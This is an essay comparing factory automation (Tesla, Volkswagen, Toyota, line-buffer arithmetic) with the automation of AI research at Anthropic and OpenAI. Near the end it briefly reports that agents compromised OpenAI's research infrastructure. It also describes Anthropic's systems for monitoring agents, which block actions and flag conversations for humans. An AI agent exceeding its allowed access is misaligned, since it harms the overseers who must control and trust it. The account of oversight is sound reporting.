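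In April 2018, nine months after production began, Tesla was making 2,270 Model 3s a week (Korosec, 2018), about 45% of its target. By then it had moved the deadline for reaching it to the end of June. Musk told CBS that the conveyor network had not worked and that Tesla had removed all of it. Hours after the interview aired, he wrote on Twitter that Tesla's excessive automation had been "my mistake" and that "humans are underrated" (BloombergQuint, *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*).

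Tesla's letter to shareholders, *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018), lists the areas where full automation had caused trouble: portions of the battery module line, part of the system for moving materials, and two steps of final assembly. Tesla had put people back into those areas, with some steps fully manual and others partly automated. It called the change temporary and still intended to return those areas to full automation.

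Musk also told investors that Tesla had automated "some pretty silly things". For example, a robot nicknamed Fluffer Bot placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs (Jalopnik, *Tesla Q1 2018 Report*, 2018).

Other automated areas worked well. The body shop was almost entirely automated and could handle more than 3,000 cars a week, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). One fully automated zone of battery module production had also reached a sustained rate of 3,000. By then, final assembly was the part of the Fremont plant that most needed work, and Tesla planned to speed it up by using less automation in a few places.

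Tesla reached 5,000 Model 3s a week in the last week of June 2018, about six months after its first deadline, partly by adding another assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. According to Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2018 2Q* (2018), the main assembly line was likely to limit production unless the company fixed certain problems.

The delay was expensive. Greentech Media's *Tesla Confident in Model 3 Ramp-Up Target* (2018) reported that Tesla used up $1.05 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2018 and that each Model 3 cost more to make than it sold for. But a new car line often loses money while output is low, so nobody can separate the cost of the robots from the ordinary cost of launching a car. The six lost months are a better measure of the damage, though they were partly due to battery production.

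### Aircraft and shoes

Boeing had a similar experience with the fuselage of its 777 airliner. Mechanics traditionally joined the metal panels by drilling holes and inserting tens of thousands of fasteners by hand. In 2014 Boeing announced that pairs of robots would do this work, one outside the fuselage and one inside. The two robots had to stay exactly synchronized on either side of a curved panel, and they left a lot of work for people to finish. In November 2019 Boeing confirmed that it was giving up the robots. Mechanics went back to inserting the fasteners by hand, but the repetitive work of drilling the holes stayed automated, done by machines that move along tracks on the fuselage.

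The sportswear company Adidas gave up for a different reason. It opened two highly automated shoe factories, called Speedfactories, in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta, to make shoes close to buyers and get new designs into shops faster. Each was meant to produce about half a million pairs a year, while Adidas sold around 400 million. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would end production at both by April 2020 and use the technology at two of its suppliers in Asia, which it said would be more economical and flexible. The machines could make shoes, so this is weaker evidence about what machines can't do than Hall 54 or the 777.

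### Where car plants stand now

The usual measure of automation in a car plant is the number of automated production steps divided by the total number of steps. It leaves out supporting work such as maintenance, quality checks and supplying parts. Jürgens gives these shares for the period just after the big push of the 1980s:

| | Press shop | Body shop | Paint shop | Final assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
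| Japan, most automated lines, 1993 | 94% | 91% | 51% | 10% |
| Volkswagen, Wolfsburg, 1991 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| United States, average plant, 1989 | – | 94% | 59% | 1.5% |

At Hall 54, Volkswagen had automated three times as much of its assembly as the best Japanese lines. By that measure the plant looks better than its reputation suggests, but it didn't save the money it was supposed to.

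The gap between the body shop and final assembly has lasted. Automation in Wolfsburg's body shop climbed to well above 90%, while assembly stayed at around 30% from the 1990s until at least 2012. A visitor to the plant has since put the robots' share of body shop work at about 97%. A Volkswagen production chief has called assembly 90% manual, which would make it only 10% automated, but the two assembly figures may measure different things. If the 30% is a share of steps, a ten-second step counts as much as a ten-minute one, so machines could do 30% of the steps and a much smaller part of the work.

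Job records at Wolfsburg point the same way. In 1978, 72.6% of the people in the assembly shop had manual production jobs such as fitting parts. In 2015 the figure was 69%. In the body shop, such jobs fell from 35.3% to 19.6%, while jobs operating, supplying or maintaining machines rose from 39.1% to 66.7%. (The 2015 body shop figures cover only the Golf, so the comparison is a little rough.)

Toyota moved further away from automated assembly. Short of workers at the end of the 1980s, it heavily automated assembly at its Tahara plant and tried to make the work more pleasant at another plant in Kyushu. It judged the Tahara automation a failure and dismantled it, but considered Kyushu a success. In 2018 it presented a new assembly hall at its Takaoka plant as a model for the future. The hall can build several different cars on one line and has one robot.

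Tesla still hopes to automate much more. In 2023 it patented an "unboxed" process that would eliminate much of the traditional assembly line. Jürgens cites projections that new methods could eventually cut the labour needed to build a car from about 10 hours to 1, but notes that car makers use few of them widely and that data on costs and benefits are lacking. Tesla has an advantage that Volkswagen lacked in 1983, because it offers few versions of each car and uses software to set them apart. Its machines therefore deal with less of the variety that the machines in Hall 54 could not handle.

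GM is also trying again at Hamtramck, which it renamed Factory Zero and converted to electric vehicles. By June 2026 it had installed more than 50 collaborative robots there, which are designed to work safely next to people (Weber 2026, *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*). The robots attach body panels alongside the remaining workers, according to the Miami Herald's *GM Cut 1,000 Workers at Its EV Plant, Then Added Robots*. GM had recently laid off more than 1,000 people at the plant, and union officials blamed the robots. ITIF's *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers* (2026) argues that weak demand for electric cars is a far more likely cause. That seems right, since 50 robots doing one kind of task could hardly do the work of 1,000 people.

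The bigger technical change at Factory Zero may be in the body shop, where machines already did the welding. Inspectors used to manually check the welds on four parts per shift. GM is now testing an AI system that checks every weld on every body during production.

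## Why did some factory tasks stay manual for decades?

By the early 1990s machines did most of the spot welding in car plants, yet in most plants people still install the wiring by hand. Both jobs are repeated many times an hour in the same factory, so repetition alone doesn't explain which jobs machines took over.

Six conditions for automation explain the pattern better. Machines took over tasks that met most of them, and tasks that failed several stayed manual:

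- **Uniform inputs.** Parts arrive in the same shape, position and orientation every time.
- **Tolerance of small variation.** The job still works when a part is slightly off.
- **Infrequent product change.** The task stays the same for long enough to repay the tooling.
- **Automatic checking.** A sensor can tell whether the job succeeded.
- **Recovery from exceptions.** The process can restart itself after an exception, or can wait cheaply until somebody comes.
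- **Savings that exceed the cost of integration.** Integration includes everything needed to make a machine work in a particular plant, such as fixtures, programming, safety fences and maintenance.

Spot welding suits robots because the panels are stiff and nearly identical, clamps hold them in place, and the robot returns to the same points on every body. Companies also had a good reason to buy the robots, because heavy welding guns tired workers and weren't very safe, as the car plant analyst Ron Harbour told BRINK. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996) found that by 1993–94 most plants made more than 80% of their welds automatically, while the average plant had automated only six steps in final assembly.

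### Parts that bend and parts that have to fit

A wiring harness is the bundle of cables and connectors that carries power and data around a car. When it is picked up, the rest flops into a new shape, so a robot that repeats a fixed movement won't find the connector where it was last time. The installer also has to thread each branch through the body and push every plug in properly. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* calls harness work the hardest assembly job to automate. Harbour and Schmidt, in *Tomorrow's Factories Will Need Better Processes, Not Just Better Robots*, expected the problem to grow because electric and self-driving cars would need longer and heavier harnesses.

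Cloth is difficult for the same reason. Some attempts to automate sewing stiffen the fabric with chemicals first so that a robot can handle it like sheet metal.

Plastic panels can be hard for robots to install because they bend. The German research institute Fraunhofer IWU is working with Volkswagen on robots that fit one of the thirteen underbody panels on the ID.3, an electric car. According to Fraunhofer IWU's *More Efficient Installation of Passenger Car Underbody Panels*, the panel is 110 cm long and 88 cm wide but only 2 mm thick. One robot grips it with suction at three points to limit the bending, and another finds the right holes and drives in the screws.

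Even a stiff part may not quite fit. A worker feels the resistance, shifts the part a little and pushes again, usually without thinking about it. According to Fraunhofer IWU, when a robot fails to engage a clip on the first try, somebody usually has to redo the work because the line leaves no time for another. The machines in Hall 54 had the same weakness.

Some plants divide such a job between a person and a machine. At Toyota's Kyushu plant, workers placed the bolts and screwed them on lightly, which needed touch, and a machine then tightened them fully, which needed strength and consistency. MacDuffie and Pil call this "automation assist" and found that it improved performance for relatively little money.

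Windscreen installation was an exception in final assembly, with two-thirds of plants using machines to apply the sealer and fit the glass. Glass is rigid, and people tended to make mistakes when they did the job by hand.

### Products that keep changing

Most car plants build several models at once, and the mix changes with demand. Harbour and Schmidt doubted that reprogramming the machines for daily schedule changes was affordable, or even possible. Parts also change during a model's life. A gripper made for one version of a panel may be useless for the next, so a plant can end up with many special tools that it can use only briefly.

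Product changes can create manual work even in the body shop, where machines usually do well. In 2014 the electric version of the Golf failed a simulated American crash test, and Volkswagen's planners decided to stiffen its frame. The line in Wolfsburg had no room for the extra robots this required, so workers handed metal sheets to the robots already there, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News.

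Product variety seems to have helped keep car assembly labour-intensive. At Ford, body and final assembly took 33 hours of labour per car in 1926 and still took 24.3 in 2008, according to figures that Jürgens collected. Labour per engine fell from 16 hours to 4.3 over the same period. Jürgens attributes the industry's slow progress since the 1970s largely to the growing number of models and options and to shorter model lives.

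Better machines can relax this condition. Nissan developed a welding system whose robots also held the body panels and could instantly rearrange themselves for a different model. American plants could keep using rigid welding equipment because each generally built only one or two models. Assembly's *Smart factories here and now* describes a metal-cutting line that took seven to eight hours to retool until a flexible system cut this to 15 minutes.

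### Faults that sensors miss and stoppages that nobody planned

Some work is easy to check automatically. A powered screwdriver can record its torque as it turns, and software can flag a screw that doesn't match the usual torque curve. A trim panel that will start to rattle in two months gives no such signal. To count assembly faults, *The International Assembly Plant study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1995) relied mainly on a survey of people who had owned their cars for three months. The survey asked about problems such as squeaks, rattles and water leaks, which the plants had evidently failed to catch.

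Cameras have helped. In 1993–94 only about 15% of plants used robots with cameras to check the dimensions of car bodies, and BMW now uses AI in several plants to find deviations. But the supplier ContiTech, which built an automated production cell in Hanover, deliberately left the visual and dimensional inspection to people, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*

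Stoppages are harder still, because the cause may be something the designers never considered. In 2014 some of the robots in Wolfsburg malfunctioned because of a faulty wireless network. One worker said employees' mobile phones had overwhelmed the network by repeatedly trying to join it. The system also tended to stop when it overheated in summer. A planner could protect the robots against phones once somebody had identified them as the problem, but that takes a person who can look for causes outside the robot.

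Such trouble was common in the early 1990s. MacDuffie and Pil saw plants work overtime, and sometimes a third shift, because some automated equipment had failure rates as high as 30%. Several plants scrapped the machines that fitted doors and bolted on wheels. MacDuffie and Pil blamed poor equipment design and inexperience with maintenance, and didn't think these jobs were impossible to automate.

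### The people who stand by

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make work harder for the people who have to deal with these faults. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument is that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

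Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. If a computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

Taking over from the automation is even harder. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators often came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant, but an emergency leaves no time for this. During a fault, the plant behaves strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants had learned by running them manually,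 and that later generations would not have that experience.

Bainbridge suggested that the machine should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. Where it isn't, operators could run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator, though simulators can't cover faults that nobody has anticipated. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

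This argument rests on psychological research and examples, not on measurements of how often operators fail. It also only partly fits car plants. Jürgens found that in 2015 about a third of the machine-related jobs in Wolfsburg's Golf body shop were simple ones, such as feeding parts into machines. Automation left people with easy tasks as well as difficult diagnosis. Lathes running overnight avoid the worst of the problem because they can stop until morning. A car line can also stop safely, but then everyone on it has to wait.

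### The arithmetic of a long line

If a line of 100 stations has no spare parts or half-built cars waiting between them, one stopped station soon stops the rest. If each station works 99.9% of the time and faults are independent, all 100 work at once, and the line runs, about 90% of the time (0.999^100).

If a line has 100 stations that each work 99% of the time, fail independently, and stop the whole line when they fail, the line runs only about 37% of the time. In an eight-hour shift, each station is down for less than five minutes, but the line is stopped for about five hours.

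| Each station works | 100 stations, no buffers | Large buffer after every tenth station |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 37% | up to 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | up to 99% |
| 99.99% | 99% | up to 99.9% |

The 37% figure applies if a station can break down even while the line is stopped. If stations break down only while they are working, their stoppages can't overlap, but the line still runs only about half the time.

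A buffer is a stock of parts or half-built cars between two stations, like the waiting places in the Ingersoll-Rand system. When a station breaks down, the stations after it can keep working from the stock, and the stations before it can keep working until the buffer is full. With large buffers after every tenth station, the line behaves like ten short lines that stop separately. If each station runs only 99% of the time, each short line still runs 90% of the time, and the whole line can come close to 90%.

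A buffer between two sections of a line must hold enough cars to keep the second section busy while the first is repaired. If the line makes a car a minute and a repair takes ten minutes, ten cars are enough. If nobody comes to make the repair until morning, no buffer of reasonable size is enough. Buffers therefore give people time to repair a fault, but someone still has to repair it.

Buffers also cost money and take up space. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) describes another drawback, that buffers hide problems. Toyota kept its buffers small partly so that every disruption would force somebody to find the cause. Small buffers make much less sense in a factory with no workers there to do that.

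Workers at manual stations act a little like buffers themselves, since they can often let a car go on when a part doesn't fit and leave the repair for later. This also makes a new manual line easier to fix. Instrumental's *When factories have a choice between robots and people*, a vendor's blog post, points out that a manual line with several faults keeps producing samples, so engineers can study all the faults at once. On a robotic line, nothing gets past the first machine with a bad fault, so engineers have to solve the problems one at a time. This may be part of why Hamtramck and Tesla's Model 3 line took so long to reach their planned speeds.

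### When the last tasks don't pay

A machine can do a job well and still lose money. According to Automotive News Europe's *Harbour report Chrysler Toyota tie for 2007 efficiency title* (2008), 3.5 hours of labour were worth about $260 to North American car makers in 2007, which works out to about $74 an hour. The other figures in the example below are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

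A line with 500 workers on each shift builds one car a minute. It runs two eight-hour shifts a day, 240 days a year, for a total of 3,840 hours. A task that takes one minute keeps one worker per shift busy, so a machine that does the task saves about $284,000 a year. Suppose the company is considering two such machines, one to fit windscreens and one to install wiring harnesses. The harness machine costs more, needs more attention and breaks down more often.

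| | Windscreen station | Harness station |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to buy and install | $400,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Labour saved per year | $284,000 | $284,000 |
| Extra maintenance per year | $71,000 | $142,000 |
| Share of time it stops the line | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Wages paid during those stoppages per year | $71,000 | $142,000 |
| Net saving per year | $142,000 | $0 |
| Time to pay back | 2.8 years | never |

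The harness station saves nothing even though it works 99.9% of the time, because each stoppage leaves 500 people idle. A machine that replaces one worker on this line loses its entire saving if it stops everyone for 0.2% of the time, even before counting maintenance. Perfect buffers would remove the cost of stoppages, but the station would still take more than ten years to pay for itself. European car makers had product cycles of six to eight years around 1990, so a new model would probably arrive before the station had paid for itself.

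MacDuffie and Pil found that more automation in the body and paint shops of car plants clearly reduced labour, but fully automating assembly steps did not, because the machines often needed so much maintenance. Cheaper robots solve only part of this problem, since setup makes up most of the cost of installing an industrial robot, according to Policy Gradients.

Whether a task is worth automating also depends on wages. If labour in the example cost a fifth as much, even the windscreen station would take 14 years to pay back. Plants in countries such as Mexico and Brazil used machines mainly for welds that needed heavy guns or that customers would see. Car makers can also move the work instead of automating it. French companies have moved much of their production to Morocco because of its low labour costs, according to Oliver Wyman's *Why Automakers Need To Focus On Labor Cost Per Vehicle*.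 *Comparative Study of Automation Strategies at VW Germany and South Africa* (Wessel, 2006) examined the same question on real assembly lines in both countries, counting staff, maintenance, planning, investment and energy for each station.

### Did the most automated plants do better?

The most careful evidence comes from the International Assembly Plant Study, which John Krafcik of MIT began in 1986 by comparing four plants. By 1990, he and John Paul MacDuffie had data on 70 plants from 24 companies.

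The researchers measured the hours of work needed for each car. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only activities that almost every plant did itself, and adjusted for the size of the car, its options and worker absences. They included the hours of maintenance staff and managers, so a plant couldn't look efficient simply by replacing assemblers with technicians. They also visited the plants and checked key answers there.

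Among 62 plants that made ordinary rather than luxury cars, the more automated ones tended to need fewer hours per car, with a strong correlation of −0.67. MacDuffie and Krafcik also divided the plants into lean and mass-production types. Lean plants kept small buffers, trained their workers broadly and expected them to solve problems, while mass-production plants had larger buffers and narrower jobs.

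| | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 30 hours, 79 defects |
| Lean production | 35 hours, 73 defects (very few plants) | 22 hours, 49 defects |

The consulting firm Oliver Wyman, where Harbour is a partner, reportedly found the opposite. Chief Executive's *Can Robots Replace Humans?* mentions a study by the firm in which the most automated factories were the least productive, but it doesn't give the number of plants, the year or the size of the difference. Harbour also said in 2018 that the highest-volume plants often had more assembly workers and fewer robots, according to Oliver Wyman's summary of a New York Times story. In the 1990s MacDuffie and Pil complained that Harbour's published figures made no adjustment for differences between cars or for how many parts a plant made itself, and the same problem may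 affect these later findings.

The International Assembly Plant Study therefore deserves much more weight, but both findings could be true. Around 1990, plants differed mainly in how far they had automated welding and painting, where machines save labour. Final assembly was on average between 1% and 2% automated in every region. The study weights each step by the labour it takes, which partly explains why this figure is so far below Volkswagen's 33%. Once nearly every plant had an automated body shop, the most automated plants would have been those that also automated more of assembly, where the savings are doubtful.

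Neither correlation can show what the robots caused. Part of the −0.67 is arithmetic, because a plant with more automated steps has fewer manual steps to count. Well-run companies may also have been better at choosing robots and more able to afford them. Struggling companies may have bought robots in the hope of catching up, as GM did, which would make automation look worse than it was. The researchers also had no good measure of how easy each car was to assemble. A car that is easy to assemble needs less labour and suits robots, so ease of assembly could produce the correlation even if the robots contributed little.

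### Was it just bad management?

GM did poorly with expensive robots while Toyota did well at NUMMI with few, which suggests that managers were the real problem. *High Performance Manufacturing* (Krafcik and Roos, 1988) compared 54 plants in 15 countries and found that management policy predicted performance better than anything else it examined. The later study supports this, since the lean plants among the more automated ones needed eight fewer hours per car. Jaikumar made a similar argument about flexible manufacturing systems.

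Even the best-managed companies left assembly to people, which suggests that bad management was not the main reason it stayed manual. Toyota, for example, tried to automate assembly at Tahara and then dismantled the equipment.

Management seems to explain how much a company gained from its machines and how much it wasted before changing course. It explains much less about why well-run and badly run companies all stopped automating at about the same point. The two explanations also overlap, because some of the conditions depend on decisions made elsewhere in the company. For example, parts fit better when the press shop works more accurately, and tasks are easier for robots when designers consult the factory early.

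### Can newer robots do the remaining work?

Newer machines adapt better to changing products. At Volkswagen's plant in Emden, an automated station joins the body to the powertrain. It detects which vehicle has arrived and adjusts its grip and movements, so it can handle different chassis and batteries without manual conversion. Collaborative robots often cost less than $50,000, and line workers can often reprogram them.

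AI may also reduce the need for uniform inputs. Policy Gradients predicts that robots that can see and control their force will handle cloth and wires directly, with less setup. Recent systems can already do parts of the harness work. But according to the same article, cameras and adaptive movement on existing robot arms still work only for repetitive, predictable actions.

Recovery from exceptions has probably changed least. Werner Geiger, a consultant quoted by Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, warns that one failed automated station can still affect large parts of a line. Workers in these plants are moving towards monitoring and problem-solving, so people still do much of the recovery work.

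Car assembly has been slow to automate so far. Geiger puts the automated share of final assembly in Western Europe at 20–35%, and people do all the assembly at BMW's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary. The reason is partly economic. Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner says that many Western carmakers have spare plant capacity and see no urgent need for more machines, while Chinese companies and new carmakers are automating much more eagerly. Gartner expects at least one carmaker to have a fully automated assembly line before the end of the decade.

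A fully automated car assembly line might succeed if companies changed the car as much as the robots. FANUC took this approach with its motor controller, removing every cable. Harbour and Schmidt suggest that wireless connections could one day replace much of a car's wiring harness, and Fraunhofer IWU recommends stiffer parts, fixed places to grip them and fewer types of screw. Pacheco says companies aiming for full automation must design their cars for robots to assemble.

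## Which parts of AI research do machines already do?

Car makers measure automation by the share of production steps that machines do, and Anthropic now measures its research in much the same way. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*.

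Anthropic introduced this index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a six-level scale from the research organization Epoch AI. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then studied how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level.

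So Claude graded its own share of the work, and it could grade only work that left a written record. That excludes whatever researchers settle in conversation or work out in their heads, which probably makes AI's share look too large. But if Anthropic graded February in the same way, the steep rise is harder to dismiss than the 26% itself.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text that the company's AI agents produce into six phases of research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January 2026, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text.

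The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a one-sentence decision can matter more than the ten thousand lines of code that follow from it. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted only the lines of production code that it could trace to Claude. People wrote only part of the rest, which also includes lines by Claude that the tracing missed and lines that ordinary software generated automatically. Company leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental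 code are included.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The measure is also rough. If Claude wrote 80% of that larger amount, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, and engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to be typing more than they used to.

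Some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent that time on the fixes, so they didn't save it four years of work. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, as Kwa (2026) points out.

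Staff estimates of the overall gain are lower than eightfold. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Claude's code seems reasonably good. Many Anthropic staff thought it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not everyone there agrees.

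Anthropic's later publications show the same trend but give no new percentage for code. Its August 2026 risk report says that Claude writes a "large majority" of merged production code and that this has made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

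METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, reached a somewhat higher estimate of the speed. It studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI. Readers can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

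### Finishing a task without help

Writing a lot of code is less useful if a person has to keep correcting it, so Anthropic also measures how often Claude finishes what an engineer asked for. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Repairing the crashing training jobs, which took Claude two hours, was one of these tasks.

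A Claude model also judged these sessions, counting one as a success if Claude had clearly done the task without needing corrections. An engineer who failed to notice a mistake wouldn't have corrected it, so some successes may be false. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month, as Anthropic acknowledges. If engineers learned which jobs Claude handles well and gave it more of those, the success rate would rise even if Claude stayed the same. The rate would understate Claude's improvement if they gave better models harder jobs. Still, a rise of fifty percentage points in six months is large for either missed mistakes or easier jobs to explain.

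OpenAI counts success differently. It used an AI classifier to judge agents' work and grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the four-to-eight-hour group, a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks. Anthropic's judge would presumably have rejected many of those sessions, so the two companies' success rates aren't directly comparable.

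OpenAI has announced that it now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. "Under human direction" is an important qualification, because the interventions show that agents often needed help even on tasks that would take a person half a day to a day.

### Running and speeding up experiments

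Anthropic's clearest evidence comes from a test scored by running time. Each time it releases a model, the company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

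The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training runs. A person given a week might also get well beyond a 4-fold speedup. The test is most useful for comparing successive models on identical work, and on that measure they improved greatly in one year. But the test covers a narrow part of research, because people chose the goal and the measure of success in advance.

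Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR tested it on a related task, a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including one on reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic says outside testing was consistent with its view that Opus 5.5 can't replace Anthropic's researchers. METR wasn't paid and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit it.

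Real experiments involve much more waiting, watching and troubleshooting than this kind of test. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents have taken on a lot of that work:

- By mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organization. Until June, their total running time had been less than that of the people.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices that outside customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.
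- Each person who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since OpenAI started counting in January 2025.

Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends all night on a bad idea still adds to the total. OpenAI's computing power also grew, which by itself would have let researchers run more experiments.

Recovering from exceptions was one of the hardest tasks to automate in factories, but agents already seem to handle many of the routine ones in AI labs. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help have also declined, and OpenAI doesn't think researchers are asking people in another channel instead.

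People still had to handle rarer exceptions. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Some other research continued, much as a factory might stop a few stations rather than the whole line.

Monitoring the agents is also mostly automated. IT之家 reports that one Anthropic system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer. FANUC's night worker in 1981 had a similar job, except that software selects what Anthropic's reviewers see.

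### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI's progress on this kind of work is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it because scores on ordinary tests say little about what a model can do in practice. The method has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and METR records how long they take.
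2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results. The chance of success usually falls as the human time gets longer.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

A 12-hour horizon therefore means that a model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model may finish much sooner. People often misread the horizon as the time a model can spend working. Even Anthropic's account describes Mythos Preview as able to "work for" at least 16 hours, but the 16 hours is how long the task would take a person.

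Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic says the horizon across all leading models has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If that pace continued, a 16-hour horizon would reach 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, in a year.

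Fifty percent is a very low standard for a chain of dependent tasks. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds half the time, all ten succeed only about once in a thousand attempts. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, but ten steps at 80% all succeed only 11% of the time. A car plant could not run with failure rates this high. Software leaves more room for failure because an agent can easily discard a bad attempt and start again, provided that something detects the failure.

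METR also began to run out of hard tasks. It placed Mythos Preview at the upper end of what it could measure without new ones, and Lee (2026) had already warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. Anthropic's best internal task-based measures of research ability also no longer distinguish between strong models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

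In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgment. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

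The first of those failures matters more here because designing good tests is part of building the next model. It also fits how the models learn, since reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up in the same way.

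Results for ordinary office work are similar. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the leading public ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI studies the AI industry and doesn't train frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence about the labs that do.

### Software factories where nobody reads the code

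Some small software teams have gone further than the AI labs and stopped reading their code altogether. The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro describes this as the last stage of a scale modelled on the levels of self-driving cars, which Willison (2026) summarizes in *The Five Levels*. Counting from zero, it has six:

| Level | Shapiro's name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | AI suggests snippets for a person to use |
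| 1 | Coding intern | AI writes unimportant pieces, and a person reviews everything |
| 2 | Junior developer | A person works alongside AI and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | AI writes most of the code, and a person reviews full-time |
| 4 | Engineering team | People manage specifications and plans, and agents do the work |
| 5 | Dark software factory | AI turns specifications into finished software |

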